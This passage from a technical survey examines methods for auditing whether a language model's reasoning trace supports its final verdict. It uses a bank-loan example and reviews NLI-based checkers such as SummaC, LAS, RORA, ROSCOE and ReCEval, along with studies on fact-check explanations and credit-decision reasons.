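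A person can write the sentences once for a fixed set of verdicts, but open questions need an automatic conversion. Chen, Choi and Durrett (2021), in *Can NLI Models Verify QA Systems' Predictions?*, trained a language model to do this. From the question "Who plays the bad guy in The Good Place?" and the answer "Ted Danson", it produces "Ted Danson plays the bad guy in The Good Place." The researchers wanted to check answers against documents, which tests grounding, but a check on reasoning needs the same conversion. The converter was fairly reliable. The researchers read 300 of their checker's errors and traced only seven to the conversion. In one of these, the question was how old the US vice president is, and the proposed answer was "Mike Pence". The converter produced a sentence saying that Mike Pence is the vice president, which turned a useless answer into a reasonable statement.

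A program first has to find the verdict in the model's output. *LogicTrack* (2026), a method for auditing reasoning with formal logic, looks for an answer in a box, then for answer tags or phrases such as "the answer is" in the last few sentences. If it finds none of these, it records the question as unanswered. An auditor should set such cases aside too, because a misread verdict looks just like one that the reasoning does not support.

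### Choosing the premise

The strictest option is to use the trace alone as the premise. This works in the running example because the model wrote out the bank's policy. If it had written only that the income covers the repayments and that the applicant has never missed a payment, nothing in the trace would connect those facts to a decision, so the trace would be neutral towards "approve", although any loan officer could follow the reasoning. Adding the question and the policy to the premise solves this.

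Adding more to the premise can defeat the purpose of the check. The applicant's file and the policy together entail "approve", so if both are in the premise, "approve" passes even when the trace is about house prices. The premise should therefore contain the rules that the model had to apply, but not the facts that it had to find. This separation is impossible in a mathematics problem, because the question contains all the facts. Running the checker again without the trace is a useful control in every case. If the score hardly changes, the trace was not what supported the verdict.

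Checkers that compare single sentences also struggle with sentences that depend on context, such as "That rules it out". Chen and colleagues had this problem with documents, so they used a model to rewrite each sentence to stand alone, changing "The series", for instance, to "The series The Good Place". This improved their results, although using the full passage worked better still on two of the five datasets. When the rewriting failed, the checker could reject a correct answer. For example, a sentence that attributed "the work" to Sun Tzu did not support the statement that Sun Tzu wrote *The Art of War*, because the title was missing.

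### Removing the trace's own conclusion

Many traces end with a line such as "So the bank should approve this application." If the premise includes that line, the checker only has to compare it with the verdict. Removing the line makes the checker judge whether the reasons support the verdict, which is harder.

| Reasons in the trace | Closing line | Verdict | Result with the line | Result without the line |
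|---|---|---|---|---|
| For approval | "So approve" | Reject | Flagged | Flagged, if the checker can combine the reasons |
| For approval | "So reject" | Reject | Likely to pass | Flagged, if the checker can combine the reasons |
| None | "So reject" | Reject | Passes | Neutral |
| For approval | "So approve" | Approve | Passes | Passes, if the checker can combine the reasons |

The two versions detect different faults, so it makes sense to run both. The version with the line is easy and catches reversals between the trace and the verdict. Only the version without it can catch a conclusion that was stated but never justified.

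Deleting the last sentence of a trace is often not enough to remove the verdict, because a model may state its answer halfway through and then check it. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026), a study of how one model's reasoning helps another, finds such statements by dividing each trace into ten segments and asking a language model for the earliest one that explicitly states the complete correct answer. The language model must not solve the problem itself or piece the answer together from separate steps. An auditor could use the same procedure to look for the model's own verdict instead of the correct answer, and then delete every statement of it.

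Blanking out individual words is riskier than deleting whole statements. In *RORA*, which presents a method for scoring explanations, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) found that models can use the grammar around the gap to guess the missing word. For instance, in "The applicant did ___ miss a payment", the verb form suggests that the missing word is "not".

### Deciding whether neutral is a failure

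Suppose that the whole trace is "The income looks fine" and the verdict is "approve". The trace is neutral towards the verdict. Researchers who use language models to grade reasoning during training treat such cases in different ways:

- *Escape the Language Prior* (2026), on models that reason about audio, fails a response only if the conclusion of the reasoning disagrees with the answer or the reasoning breaks off early. The loan decision would probably pass.
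- *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), on safety training, awards 0.4 points for a perfectly consistent answer, 0.2 if there are small leaps or unstated assumptions, and 0 if the answer is unrelated to the reasoning or contradicts it. The loan decision might get 0.2.
- *SAIL-RL* fails answers that are unrelated to the reasoning or bring in new information, and it requires the reasoning to lead to the answer without gaps. The loan decision would probably fail.

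Chen and colleagues also counted neutral as a failure, rejecting an answer whenever an NLI model predicted either neutral or contradiction. The model, which had no training on their task, rejected 78.5% of the answers proposed for unanswerable questions and accepted 82.5% of the correct answers to answerable ones, a balanced accuracy of 80.5%.

Their checkers rightly rejected some correct answers because the passage didn't support them. For example, Ted Danson does play the villain in *The Good Place*, but the passage mentions only that his character welcomes a woman to the afterlife. Cases like this made up 23 of the 100 errors that the researchers read from one dataset and 42 of the 100 from another. An audit of reasoning would not count them as errors, because the auditor wants to know when a trace fails to support a correct verdict.

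An audit should therefore count neutral as a failure, particularly since perfunctory and absent reasoning were the most common problems Santano's scanner flagged. It should still record neutral cases separately from contradictions, because a neutral trace may only be missing something obvious, whereas a contradictory trace supports a different verdict from the one the model gave.

### How one sentence can decide the score

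Zero-shot SummaC finds each summary sentence's highest entailment score against any source sentence, then averages these scores. A verdict is only one sentence, so its final score is its highest entailment score against any sentence in the trace. Laban and colleagues describe this method as highly sensitive to extreme values even on ordinary summaries.

The following trace shows what can go wrong. The model first considers rejecting the application, then drops the idea and argues for approval. Each number is an invented probability that the text on the left entails the hypothesis at the top.

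| Premise | "The bank should approve this application." | "The bank should reject this application." |
|---|---|---|
| "The applicant has just changed jobs, so the bank should reject this application." | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| "But wait, bank policy does not mention job changes." | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| "The applicant's income covers the repayments." | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| "The applicant has never missed a payment." | 0.10 | 0.01 |
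| "The policy is to approve everyone with enough income and no missed payments." | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Highest single sentence (zero-shot SummaC) | 0.22 | 0.95 |
| The whole trace at once | 0.93 | 0.04 |

If the model's verdict is "reject", SummaC gives it 0.95 and misses the mismatch between the reasoning and the verdict. The score comes entirely from an idea that the model abandoned one sentence later. If the verdict is "approve", SummaC gives it only 0.22 even though the reasoning supports it, because approval follows from the last three sentences together, not from any one of them.

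SummaC's learned version, which counts how many values fall into each band, would probably not help much. The counts do not record sentence order, so an idea the model dropped at the start looks the same as a conclusion it reached at the end. SummaC was also trained on news summaries, where a well-supported sentence normally has one high value among many low ones.

Checkers that read a long premise at once, such as MiniCheck or the large T5 model from *TRUE*, can in principle avoid both errors, but they still have to recognise that "But wait" retracts the previous sentence.

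### Scoring every possible verdict

A single score is hard to interpret. If the trace entails "approve" with a probability of 0.38, the support may be weak, or the model may just have expressed itself cautiously. Contrastive scoring helps by running the checker on every verdict that the model could have given and comparing the winner with the one it gave. For a trace T, a given verdict v and the other possible verdicts u, the margin is

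margin = score(T, v) − highest score(T, u)

A negative margin means that the trace supports another verdict better. In this invented example, the checker reads the whole trace and the bank has three options:

| Trace | Approve | Reject | Refer to a senior officer | Verdict given | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear case for approval | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.05 | Reject | −0.89 |
| Cautious case for approval | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.11 | Approve | 0.27 |
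| Rambling about interest rates | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | Refer | 0.01 |

With an ordinary threshold of 0.5, the checker would flag all three decisions. Contrastive scoring correctly flags the first and clears the second, but it also clears the third, because one verdict always scores highest even when the trace supports none. The top verdict should therefore also have to reach a minimum score or lead by a minimum margin.

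The method needs a list of alternatives, so it suits labels and option letters better than open answers. Any error in the underlying scores also carries over to the comparison. With the sentence-by-sentence values from the previous table, "reject" would score 0.95 and "approve" 0.22, so the comparison would confirm the wrong result.

Researchers in summarisation have used a similar comparison to test checkers. In one test, a checker sees a sentence from a news article and two summary sentences, and has to prefer the only one consistent with the article sentence. Wang and colleagues report that QAGS did so in 72.1% of 373 cases, compared with 64.1% for an NLI model and 50% for guessing. Luo, Xie and Ananiadou (2023), in *ChatGPT as a Factual Inconsistency Evaluator for Text Summarization*, gave the same task to an early version of ChatGPT. They counted a response as a failure if it called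 both summaries consistent or both inconsistent.

### Asking what the trace concludes

Question-answering checkers work poorly on short verdicts. QAGS builds its questions around names and noun phrases, and "reject" contains neither. Writing the verdict as "The bank should reject this application" supplies two noun phrases, which might produce the questions "Who should reject this application?" and "What should the bank reject?" Neither question is about what the bank should do, which is what the check needs to test.

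Even if the questions were suitable, there would be too few of them. On summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, the correlation between QAGS and human ratings was 0.55 with 20 questions but only 0.42 with five. When a summary yields fewer than 20 usable questions, QAGS randomly resamples them to reach 20, which adds no information if there are only two.

Reversing the procedure works better. Instead of generating questions from the verdict, the checker can hide it and ask a second model what the trace concludes:

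1. Remove the verdict from the output and, for the stricter test, every statement of it in the trace.
2. Give the second model, the reader, the question, the possible verdicts and the trace.
3. Ask which verdict the reasoning leads to, and allow "none" as an answer.
4. Compare the reader's answer with the hidden verdict.

In the loan example, the reader should answer "approve", which does not match the verdict "reject". Given the trace about interest rates, it should answer "none". Like contrastive scoring, this method compares the possible verdicts with one another, but the reader can follow an argument over several sentences and gives one answer instead of a set of scores.

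In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used a reader of this kind for a different purpose, to find out how early a trace reveals its answer to a multiple-choice question. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash the question and the first part of a trace, and asked it to name the option the model had settled on or answer "N/A". The "N/A" option was meant to discourage Gemini from working out the answer from its own knowledge.

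The main weakness of this method is that the reader may answer from its own knowledge instead of from the trace. Suppose a trace supports option C, but the model gives the correct answer, B. A reader that can answer the question without the trace might also choose B, and the check would miss the mismatch. An auditor can estimate the size of this problem by asking the reader the same questions without the traces.

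### Simulatability and leakage

Comparing an observer's predictions with and without an explanation is an established way to evaluate explanations. A model is simulatable to the extent that an observer can predict its outputs. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, measured how much a written explanation helps with this. If x is the question, ê the explanation and ŷ the model's output, the benefit of one explanation is

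1[ŷ | x, ê] − 1[ŷ | x]

The first term is 1 if the observer predicts the output correctly from the question and the explanation, and 0 otherwise. The second term is scored the same way, but the observer sees only the question. The benefit is therefore 1 if the explanation turned a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it did the opposite, and 0 if it made no difference.

An explanation can earn this benefit just by stating the answer. Hase and colleagues call this leakage, and count an explanation as leaking if the observer can predict the output from it without seeing the question. Their measure, LAS, calculates the average benefit separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations and then takes the mean of the two averages. Here is an invented example with 100 loan decisions:

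| Group | Decisions | Correct without the trace | Correct with the trace | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 62 | 78 | 0.20 |
| Non-leaking | 20 | 10 | 9 | −0.05 |

The plain average over all 100 decisions is 0.15, but LAS is (0.20 − 0.05) / 2 = 0.075 because it gives the small group the same weight as the large one.

The observer in these experiments was a small T5 model. To check whether it could stand in for a person, three of the researchers did the same task on 600 examples. Their judgments of leakage agreed fairly well with the model's (a rank correlation of 0.53), but their benefit scores agreed less well (0.29). By the model's estimate, about 85% of human explanations leaked in a set of common-sense questions and about 97% in a set of NLI examples.

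Those figures are so high partly because the leakage test does not distinguish stating a verdict from justifying it. The three statements in the loan trace entail "approve", so an observer could predict that verdict from the trace alone, and the trace would count as leaking even without a closing line. Hase and colleagues do not regard leakage as a fault in an explanation. An auditor checking whether a trace supports its verdict hopes to find this kind of leakage, so LAS corrects for too much.

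LAS also breaks down when every explanation leaks, since one of its two groups is then empty. Jiang and colleagues designed RORA to handle such cases. It tries to make the evaluating model ignore the words that give away the answer:

1. A very small model learns to predict the answer from the explanation alone. Because it is too simple to follow an argument, it relies on giveaway words, and the researchers identify the words that influence it most.
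2. A language model rewrites those words to suit each possible answer, which produces altered copies of every explanation.
3. A larger model learns to predict the correct answer from the question and the explanation, with a penalty if it relies on anything that works in some copies but not in others. The giveaway words no longer help it.

The RORA score is the average gain in the log probability of the correct answer compared with a model that sees only the question:

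score = average of [ log p(y | x, r) − log p(y | x) ]

Here y is the correct answer and r the explanation. Jiang and colleagues tested this on yes-or-no questions that need background knowledge. In one of their examples, the human explanation of why Chuck Norris could ride a horse is that he is a person and people can ride horses. They compared human explanations with three artificial kinds. RQ in the table is an older measure, which *REV* (2022) describes as the benefit calculated for correct answers, with no adjustment for leakage. The rows use different scales, so values can only be compared within a row.

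| Measure | Human explanation | Human explanation plus "The answer is True" | Question and answer merged into one statement | Only "The answer is True" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RQ | 0.138 | 0.406 | 0.376 | 0.406 |
| LAS | 0.024 | Undefined | 0.131 | Undefined |
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |

With RQ, an explanation that only states the answer scores almost three times as high as a real one. RORA scores the real explanation much higher than the empty ones, and adding the answer to it barely changes its score. This is strong evidence that an auditor should neutralise a trace's closing line before testing its reasons. RORA is not a convenient auditing tool, because it needs a training set of explanations with correct answers. It also rewards explanations that help predict the correct answer, whereas an auditor needs to know whether the trace supports the answer the model gave.

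### Checking every step: ROSCOE and ReCEval

All the methods so far use the trace to judge the verdict. ROSCOE and ReCEval instead apply entailment models throughout a chain of reasoning that ends with the verdict.

ROSCOE is a set of 18 measures, two of which use an NLI model. If h₁ to h_N are the steps, with the final answer as the last one, s₁ to s_T are the sentences of the question and its context, and p_contr is the probability of contradiction, they are

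self-consistency = 1 − max p_contr(hᵢ, hⱼ), over all pairs of steps

source consistency = 1 − max p_contr(hᵢ, sⱼ), over all steps and source sentences

Both formulas leave out neutrality and depend on a single pair of sentences. In the trace about the job change, the abandoned remark contradicts "approve", so a sound decision would get a low self-consistency score. In the original loan trace, no single statement contradicts "reject", so the mismatch could go undetected.

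Prasad, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *ReCEval*, treat a chain of reasoning as an informal proof. They split each step into its premises and its conclusion and calculate three scores:

- Correctness within a step: the probability that the premises, joined together, entail the conclusion. A neutral relation gets a low score. (A looser version allows for unstated premises by measuring how much easier the premises make it to predict the conclusion.)
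- Correctness across steps: 1 minus the highest probability that the conclusion contradicts any part of the question or any earlier conclusion.
- Informativeness: how much the step raises the probability of the model's final answer, calculated as log p(answer | steps up to and including this one) − log p(answer | earlier steps).

For each of these, the chain's score is its lowest step score. *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* (2024) prefers the geometric mean for similar step scores, on the grounds that one weak step does not always ruin an argument. With five steps at 0.9 and one at 0.2, the minimum is 0.2 and the geometric mean is 0.70. The minimum is safer for an auditor, although it will flag more traces that digress before reaching a well-supported verdict.

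Prasad and colleagues compared the two systems on chains with deliberate errors and on model-written chains that people had rated. The table gives Somers' D, a rank correlation that is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for no relation. When the labels are yes or no, it equals 2 × AUROC − 1, so 0.25 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.63.

| Type of chain | What the score should detect | ROSCOE's two NLI measures | ReCEval's correctness measures |
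|---|---|---|---|
| Science explanations with deliberate errors | Invented information | 0.20 | 0.89 |
| Science explanations with deliberate errors | Negated statements | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Model answers to school mathematics problems | Logical errors | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Model answers to school mathematics problems | Overall quality | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Model answers to questions about a passage | Logical errors | 0.01 | 0.16 |
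| Model answers to questions about a passage | Overall quality | 0.20 | 0.22 |

The first row shows how much it matters whether a checker accepts neutral statements. Invented information is usually neutral towards the rest of the chain, so a search for contradictions misses it. ReCEval's results on a development set confirm this. Its contradiction test scored only 0.14 on invented information, while its entailment test scored 0.71. Both tests did well on negated statements (0.90 and 0.84), which do create contradictions.

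Both systems did far worse on reasoning that models had written. Golovneva and colleagues found the same drop in their own tests of ROSCOE. They also found that no fixed threshold worked on every dataset. One ROSCOE measure scores how closely a whole chain agrees with its source. When they used it to detect repeated steps, a threshold that suited one dataset would have flagged almost every chain in another, including the flawless ones.

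None of these tests isolates the step from the trace to the verdict. ROSCOE's nine error types include steps that contradict each other, but not a final answer that departs from the reasoning. ReCEval's entailment test takes its premises from within the same step, and a bare "reject" contains none. Its contradiction test compares the verdict with one earlier conclusion at a time, so it misses contradictions that arise only from several statements together.

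ReCEval's informativeness score seems the most promising part here because it measures progress towards the model's own answer. If the probability of "reject" is 0.5 before the model writes the bank's policy and 0.1 afterwards, the policy sentence scores ln(0.1) − ln(0.5) = −1.61, which suggests that the reasoning leads away from the verdict. Prasad and colleagues tested the score on a different fault, steps that add nothing. Every step had a positive score in 72.7% of good chains, but in only 35% to 39% of chains with a repeated, paraphrased or irrelevant step. More than a quarter of the good chains therefore had at least one step without a positive score, so a single negative score does not show that a trace fails to support its verdict.

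## How well do the checkers detect unsupported verdicts in direct tests?

The tests of ROSCOE and ReCEval covered many kinds of fault at once. Three other studies, on explanations of fact-checks, steps in language models' answers, and reasons for credit decisions, come closer to testing whether stated reasons support a conclusion. In all three, NLI models with no training on the task did badly, although in two the same models were good at checking facts against a source. Training on pairs of reasons and verdicts helped a lot in the one study that tried it, but the models may have learned something simpler than inference.

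### Explanations of fact-checks

Kotonya and Toni (2020), in *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking for Public Health Claims*, collected 11,832 health claims from news and fact-checking websites. Each claim has a label (true, false, mixture or unproven) and a short explanation by a journalist. One claim is that children who watch "Peppa Pig" for at least half an hour a day are more likely to develop autism. The label is "false", and the explanation is that neither the Harvard study behind the claim nor its supposed author exists. Kotonya and Toni also trained two summarisation models to write such explanations, one on these health claims and one on claims about other subjects.

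They tested whether each explanation fits its claim with two rules:

- The every-sentence rule, which they call strong global coherence: every sentence in the explanation must entail the claim.
- The no-contradiction rule, or weak global coherence: no sentence in the explanation may contradict the claim.

Five people checked the explanations for 25 claims, and three NLI models checked the explanations for the whole test set. The table shows the share of explanations that passed.

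| Writer of the explanations | Rule | People | NLI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists | Every sentence | 76.8% | 1.3% to 8.7% |
| Journalists | No contradiction | 98.4% | 75.9% to 87.6% |
| Model trained on other claims | Every sentence | 53.6% | 0.5% to 8.3% |
| Model trained on other claims | No contradiction | 88.8% | 76.4% to 89.5% |
| Model trained on health claims | Every sentence | 60.4% | 0.6% to 7.6% |
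| Model trained on health claims | No contradiction | 76.8% | 76.2% to 89.7% |

Kotonya and Toni concluded that NLI models are a reliable substitute for people on the no-contradiction rule but a poor one on the every-sentence rule, though they said a larger human study would have to confirm this. The human figure of 76.8% matches 96 out of 125 individual judgments. With only 25 explanations, chance could move that figure by 7 to 17 points in either direction, depending on how closely the five annotators agreed. Even a 17-point shift would be far too small to explain the 68-point gap.

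### How much of the gap comes from the every-sentence rule

The every-sentence rule is unsuitable for most reasoning. The loan trace would fail it because its three statements entail "approve" only in combination. Even when every sentence does entail the claim, an NLI model that correctly classified half of such sentences would pass only one in eight three-sentence explanations. Kotonya and Toni's printed example of a successful explanation is a single sentence, which largely restates the claim that a list of chemicals accurately describes a banana.

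The rule also uses the claim, not the verdict, as the hypothesis. Only about half of the claims in the dataset are true, so even a perfect NLI model would pass only about half of the journalists' explanations. The annotators passed 76.8%, so they cannot have applied the rule literally unless their 25 claims included unusually many true ones. Judging by the published samples from their questionnaire, they seem to have answered easier questions, namely whether any sentences in the explanation contradict each other and which label they would give the claim after considering the entire explanation.

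Two later studies repeated the comparison. *RU22Fact* (Zeng, Ding and colleagues, 2024) used claims about the Russia-Ukraine war and had five people judge 100 samples. The judges found that 58.2% of the reference explanations satisfied the every-sentence rule, compared with 24.1% according to an NLI model based on RoBERTa and 37.7% according to one based on BERT. About 63% of the dataset's claims are true, so the human figure is at least compatible with the literal rule. The gap between the human and model figures is much smaller than in 2020.

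In *Tell Me Why*, Zarharan, Wullschleger and colleagues (2024) retested the health claims using a stronger NLI model trained on several datasets, and 22.0% of the journalists' explanations passed. The original code was never released, so they rebuilt the two rules from the published description, which makes the comparison with the 2020 results approximate.

These results allow a rough breakdown of the 68-point gap between people and the best NLI model in 2020. About 25 points could come from testing the claim instead of the verdict, and a better NLI model recovers another 13. The remaining 30 or so come from judging each sentence alone and from the checkers' own mistakes. Giving an NLI model the whole explanation as one premise would help separate these two causes, but the three studies report only sentence-by-sentence results.

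A low pass rate would matter less if the scores still ranked explanations correctly. Zeng and colleagues' RoBERTa model ranked the reference explanations and three systems in the same order as people did, although all its percentages were too low. But their BERT model gave its highest scores to the two systems that people rated lowest.

In the study by Zarharan and colleagues, the automatic ranking of the systems was almost the reverse of the human ranking. They gave language models a health claim, its label and a summary of the article about it, and asked for an explanation. People then read 52 explanations from each of five systems. The last column of the table shows how many explanations added no outside information, left out nothing important, and led the reader to the correct label.

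| System | Passed the every-sentence rule (NLI model) | Met all three criteria (people) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, without worked examples | 1.4% | 76.9% |
| Llama-70B, without worked examples | 4.0% | 65.4% |
| GPT-4, with worked examples | 15.3% | 42.3% |
| Vicuna-13B, fine-tuned | 30.5% | 36.5% |
| Llama-70B, with worked examples | 30.4% | 32.7% |

Length probably explains much of this. Thorough explanations contain background sentences that do not entail the claim, which makes them less likely to pass than a bare restatement of a true claim. The human ranking also depends on the criteria, and GPT-4 with worked examples came first, at 38.5%, when people penalised repetition as well. The journalists' own explanations met the three criteria only 25% of the time, often because they contained information missing from the summary, so they are an unreliable standard for any checker.

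### Agreement about contradictions

The better results on the no-contradiction rule are weaker evidence than they appear. An NLI model that answered "neutral" to everything would fail every explanation under the every-sentence rule and pass every one under the no-contradiction rule, and the models of 2020 came close to this pattern. Similar pass rates also do not show that people and models objected to the same explanations, and Kotonya and Toni do not compare their judgments case by case.

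The NLI models did not detect a difference that showed up in the human ratings. People found contradictions more often in explanations from the model trained on health claims (76.8% passed) than in those from the model trained on other claims (88.8% passed), but each NLI model scored the two systems within about half a point of each other.

The rule also passes every explanation of a claim labelled "false". A good explanation of a false claim should contradict it, so Kotonya and Toni count such contradictions as neutral. But the rule accepts explanations that entail the claim too.

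Zarharan and colleagues print one explanation that satisfies both rules even though it contradicts the verdict. The claim was that the Obama administration had shut down the Amber Alert programme, which broadcasts news of abducted children, because of a government shutdown. The fine-tuned Vicuna model received the label "false" and had to explain it, but it repeated the claim word for word. This explanation would fail if the hypothesis were the verdict instead of the claim.

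The apparent agreement between checkers and people also depends on the choice of model. In *RU22Fact*, 96.6% of the reference explanations passed the human check and 95.0% passed the RoBERTa model's, but only 60.2% passed the BERT model's, although both models were trained on the same NLI dataset.

### From checking facts to checking inferences

None of these studies measured how well the same NLI models check facts, so the poor results might just reflect weak models. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) makes it possible to compare how well a model checks facts with how well it checks inferences. Its dataset, REVEAL, contains 1,002 answers by three older language models to questions that require several steps of reasoning. Annotators marked which of the 3,360 steps bring in facts and which draw inferences. They judged the facts against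 Wikipedia passages, and the inferences against the question and the earlier steps.

The inference labels don't depend on whether the underlying facts are correct. An inference from a wrong population figure for Texas counts as correct if it follows from that figure. Another model correctly writes that a black widow is a spider and peaches are a fruit, but its inference that a black widow would have a use for peaches fails. The labels are therefore a good match for reasoning-to-verdict consistency, although they cover intermediate conclusions as well as final answers.

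Jacovi and colleagues tested a version of the large T5 model from *TRUE*, trained on five datasets of NLI and fact-checking examples, and four general language models, each given up to eight worked examples in its prompt. In the table, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. The last row shows what a checker would score on inferences if it accepted everything.

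| Checker | Facts, macro-F1 | Inferences, macro-F1 | F1 on correct inferences | F1 on faulty inferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 trained on NLI | 88.4 | 47.3 | 57.6 | 37.1 |
| PaLM-2-L | 85.9 | 77.6 | 90.3 | 64.9 |
| Flan-PaLM-540B | 85.1 | 68.6 | 90.2 | 47.1 |
| GPT-3 | 81.4 | 59.4 | 86.7 | 32.2 |
| Flan-UL2-20B | 65.2 | 59.4 | 85.1 | 33.8 |
| Accepting everything | | 44.4 | 88.9 | 0 |

T5 was the best checker of facts, ahead of models up to about 50 times its size. On inferences it had the lowest macro-F1 of the five, barely above the score for accepting everything. But it failed in a different way from the others. The general models accepted too much, and two of them were worse than T5 at identifying faulty inferences. T5 rejected too much. Jacovi and colleagues report four correct inferences for every faulty one in this test, and at that ratio T5's F1 scores imply that it caught about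 75% of the faulty inferences but accepted only about 43% of the correct ones, a balanced accuracy of 0.59. (The dataset's overall counts put the share of correct inferences nearer 85%. On that basis T5 caught almost all the faulty ones and its balanced accuracy was about 0.70, but it still accepted only 40% of the correct ones.)

Jacovi and colleagues attribute the failure to T5's training on simple factual claims, which did not prepare it for complex logical structures. The way they prepared the text may also have contributed. Their prompt for the language models contains the earlier steps and the step being checked, but not the original question. If T5 received the same input, it had to classify steps such as "So the answer is no" without seeing the question. An accurate NLI model should label such a step neutral, and so reject it. The language models also lacked the question, but they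 could learn from the worked examples how to treat these steps.

In one comparison, PaLM-2-L had a macro-F1 of 61.9 when it judged a whole answer, including its facts, in a single decision. Judging the steps one by one and rejecting an answer if any step failed raised this to 76.4.

Newer checkers' high scores on REVEAL do not show whether they have closed the gap, because LLM-AggreFact uses REVEAL only to test grounding.

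*GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026), a newer dataset, again separates mistakes in using evidence from mistakes in deduction. It contains 2,044 human-labelled steps from ten more recent models' step-by-step answers to questions about given passages. Mistakes in using evidence include attaching a fact to the wrong person. Mistakes in deduction include treating a sufficient condition as a necessary one or drawing a stronger conclusion than the premises allow. Pham and colleagues report that current models still have much room for improvement as judges of these steps. They chose traces on which three language-model judges had disagreed, so the test is harder than an ordinary audit.

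*GRACE* also applies a stricter standard than an audit of reasoning needs. A step passes only if the passage supports it, directly or by valid deduction, so a valid inference from a misread date fails. Checking the answer is no substitute for checking the steps, because 49.5% of the dataset's traces with at least one unsupported step still reached the right answer.

### Reasons for credit decisions

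*Natural Language Inference as a Judge* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at American Express, is the study closest to the loan example. The researchers gave three small language models descriptions of 100 applicants from a public German credit dataset, half of them good risks and half bad. Each model first classified the applicant and then listed its reasons. Because the reasons came after the verdict, the study examines whether they are consistent with it, not whether they caused it.

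Two of the researchers read all 1,872 reasons and found factual errors in 72 (3.9%). Another 329 (17.6%), which the paper calls causality issues, were factually sound but did not support the verdict, because the model had cited something unfavourable as a reason for a positive classification, or the reverse.

To check the facts, the researchers gave an NLI model the applicant's description as the premise and the reason as the hypothesis. To check the link to the verdict, they used the reason as the premise and the verdict as the hypothesis. They ignored the probability of neutrality and calculated

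score = P(entailment) / (P(entailment) + P(contradiction))

A score below 0.5 counted as an error. This formula can turn a tiny difference in probability into a confident result. Suppose an NLI model tests whether "The applicant has had the same job for seven years" entails "This applicant is a good credit risk", and assigns probabilities of 0.96 to neutral, 0.01 to entailment and 0.03 to contradiction. The score is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.03) = 0.25, so the checker flags a good reason. Since one fact about an applicant rarely settles the decision, an accurate NLI model should label most of these pairs neutral, and the score then depends on the small probability that remains.

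To get these probabilities from the general language models, the researchers asked whether the premise implies the hypothesis, yes or no, and compared the probabilities of the two answers. For GPT-4o (2024), they instead asked ten times and took the share of "yes" answers. The table gives the AUROC of some of the models before any fine-tuning. DeBERTa, BART and RoBERTa are fairly small encoders already trained on NLI.

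| Model | Errors of fact | Reasons that support the wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| BART | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| RoBERTa | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.55 | 0.53 |

Every model was worse at checking whether the reasons supported the verdict than at checking the facts. Gemma scored below 0.5, so it tended to rate the bad reasons above the good ones.

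Wu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that NLI detects both kinds of error effectively, partly because the three encoders scored bad reasons significantly lower than good ones (p < 0.01). But a significant difference can be too small to be useful. They used the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which is based on the same pairwise comparisons as AUROC. With 329 bad reasons and roughly 1,470 good ones, an AUROC of about 0.54 is enough for p < 0.01. The test also assumes that the cases are independent, but these reasons all concern the same 100 applicants.

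An auditor would care more about what share of the flags are right. The researchers report the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision as the threshold becomes looser. Random guessing scores about the base rate, here 0.18. DeBERTa scored 0.21 and GPT-4o 0.19, so their flags would be hardly better than a random sample of the reasons. RoBERTa did best, at 0.36. The researchers call the current performance of NLI-based detection suboptimal and advise evaluating it thoroughly before using it in practice.

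### Where the studies agree and differ

Checkers did worse on inferences than on facts in two studies with different data, models and measures, so the drop is unlikely to be an accident of either study. Splitting up the text doesn't fully explain it. The fact-check studies and Wu and colleagues gave the NLI models one sentence at a time, so the models could not combine reasons, but Jacovi and colleagues supplied all the earlier steps together and T5 still did badly.

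Results are mixed on whether general language models do better. On REVEAL, all four had a higher macro-F1 than T5 on inferences. On the credit decisions, GPT-4o did worse than all three encoders, although it is a much stronger model than GPT-3. The prompts most likely explain the difference. Jacovi and colleagues showed their models worked examples, whereas Wu and colleagues asked a bare yes-or-no question and acknowledged that better prompts might have helped. The literal answer to their question would also be "no" for most good reasons, since a steady job, for example, does not strictly imply good credit.

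The studies also differ in the kind of reasoning they test. For news headlines, Kotonya and Toni used the article's opening paragraph as the explanation, so many of the fact-check explanations are not arguments. Each credit reason is a single consideration that can count for or against the applicant without deciding the outcome. REVEAL has real chains of inference, but they average only 3.4 steps. None of the three main studies used the long traces that current models write, and none tested MiniCheck or the decision models of 2026. Their results are strong evidence about ordinary NLI models on short reasoning, but much weaker evidence about the best checkers available now.

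### Ratings and recommendations

Some recommender systems predict how many stars a customer would give a product and write an explanation for the prediction. Raczyński, Lango and Stefanowski (2023), in *The Problem of Coherence in Natural Language Explanations of Recommendations*, argue that an explanation can be useful only if it agrees with the predicted rating, and that the usual quality measures do not capture this agreement. They checked one leading system's explanations by hand and proposed an automatic measure of coherence.

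*Curr-RLCER* (2026), which presents a method for training such systems, measures coherence by having a reader infer a rating from the explanation. The reader can be GPT-3.5, a sentiment classifier or a person. If r₁ is the rating that the system predicted and r₂ the one that the reader inferred, both from 1 to 5, then

coherence = 1 − |r₁ − r₂| / 4

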